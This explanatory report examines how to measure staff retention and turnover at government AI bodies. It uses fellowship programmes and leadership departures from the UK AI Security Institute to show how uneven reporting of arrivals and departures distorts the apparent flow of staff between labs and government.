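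Outside programmes also supply staff to the US government through limited-term fellowships. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. Because the programmes arrange the first job, the share of fellows still in government a year or more after the fellowship ends is more informative than the initial placement rate.

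The share of all fellows now in government can be much higher than the share who stay after their fellowships end. In a hypothetical programme with two cohorts of 50, the first finished a year ago and 20 of its members still work in government, while the second is still serving. The programme could truthfully report that 70% of its fellows are in government, although only 40% of those who have finished are still there.

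The retention rate also depends on how the remaining 30 members of the first cohort are classified. Suppose 15 of them went to think tanks that work on AI policy. A funder who wanted more expertise inside government would count them as losses, while one who wanted more people in AI policy would report 70% retention for the first cohort. That rate happens to match the misleading figure for both cohorts, which is a good reason for a programme to publish the number of fellows in each type of job instead of one percentage.

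### Arrivals announced, departures discovered

The best evidence on departures from the UK's AI Safety Institute is about its leaders, because anyone compiling the data can track them by name. In March 2025 the institute's *AISI Team* page listed six leaders.

| Name | Post in March 2025 | Latest known position | Source for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Same post, June 2026 | – |
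| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Same post, June 2026 | – |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair from autumn 2026, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford | Government notice |
| Oliver Ilott | Director | Interim director general for AI in the parent department, autumn 2025 | Press report |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist | Leaving to start a nonprofit, 2026 | His own website |
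| Yarin Gal | Research director | "Former Research Director" | Caption on the careers page |

If nobody has moved since these sources appeared, two of the six are in the same post, three are still at the institute and four still work for government in some capacity. Retention after about a year and a half is therefore 33%, 50% or 67%, depending on the definition. Six people are too few to estimate a rate for the whole staff, and leaders' careers are unusual.

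Irving's case is the clearest example of uneven reporting. Hogarth announced his arrival from Google DeepMind in an official progress report. The institute later published *Why I joined AISI*, in which Irving explained his choice, partly for people considering a similar move. He announced his departure on his personal site, in *Reflections on AISI*, citing family reasons and a plan to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment research organisation. By the autumn of 2026 the AI Security Institute had changed his title on its careers page to "Former Chief Scientist" but kept his endorsement, in which he calls the work "extremely motivating". The same page lists Gal as "Former Research Director" and doesn't include either man's next employer.

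Some datasets would miss even Irving's well-documented move from a lab to government. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024, after time spent on travel and mathematics. That gap is too long to count as a move between jobs under the U.S. Census Bureau's method.

The government announced Leung's departure from her full-time posts, though under a headline about her new appointments. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she was stepping back for personal reasons and mentions her fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. But she was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and most technical staff would get no such announcement.

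Other departures became public by chance. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, announced on social media in August 2024 that he was leaving the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). GovInsider reported Wallich's move to the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit, because a journalist interviewed him after he changed jobs.

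Arrivals can go unannounced too. The institute did not confirm that Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Ilott until Transformer asked about it. But employers usually have more reason to publicise arrivals than departures. Announcing that a recruit came from OpenAI helps to attract others, while announcing that someone had left for OpenAI would deter them. Employers also learn where recruits came from through their applications, but leavers need not say where they are going.

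The effect on the apparent direction of movement is simple to work out:

*apparent ratio of arrivals to departures = true ratio × (share of arrivals reported ÷ share of departures reported)*

Suppose 20 people join the institute from frontier labs and 20 leave it for frontier labs. If the public learns the previous employer of 15 recruits but the next employer of only five leavers, the institute seems to gain three people from the labs for every one it loses to them, even though its net gain from the labs is zero.

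Part of the gap between arrivals and departures must be real, because an institute can't grow from about 30 technical staff to over 100 without hiring many more people than it loses. It is likely to keep growing, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million for the institute, announced in October 2026. But it could still be losing more people to the labs than it hires from them.

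Senior figures who leave government for AI labs may get more publicity than those who arrive. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. The chair of Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the minister, calling this "a clear conflict of interest" and asking what safeguards the government had put in place (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford is not a safety researcher, but a senior leader of the institute who joined a lab would probably attract similar attention.

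Irving and Wallich both chose nonprofits, but two people are too few to show where researchers usually go after leaving the institute. Junior researchers' moves are even harder to trace because politicians and journalists rarely follow them.

The author lists on the institute's published research would be a better starting point for junior staff. A compiler could look up where everyone who listed the institute as their employer on a 2024 paper works now, including people whose departure nobody announced. This would miss staff whose work the institute keeps private, and The New York Times reports that it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Those staff may also have different careers from their colleagues, since people who work on classified projects could find it harder to show their work to a new employer.
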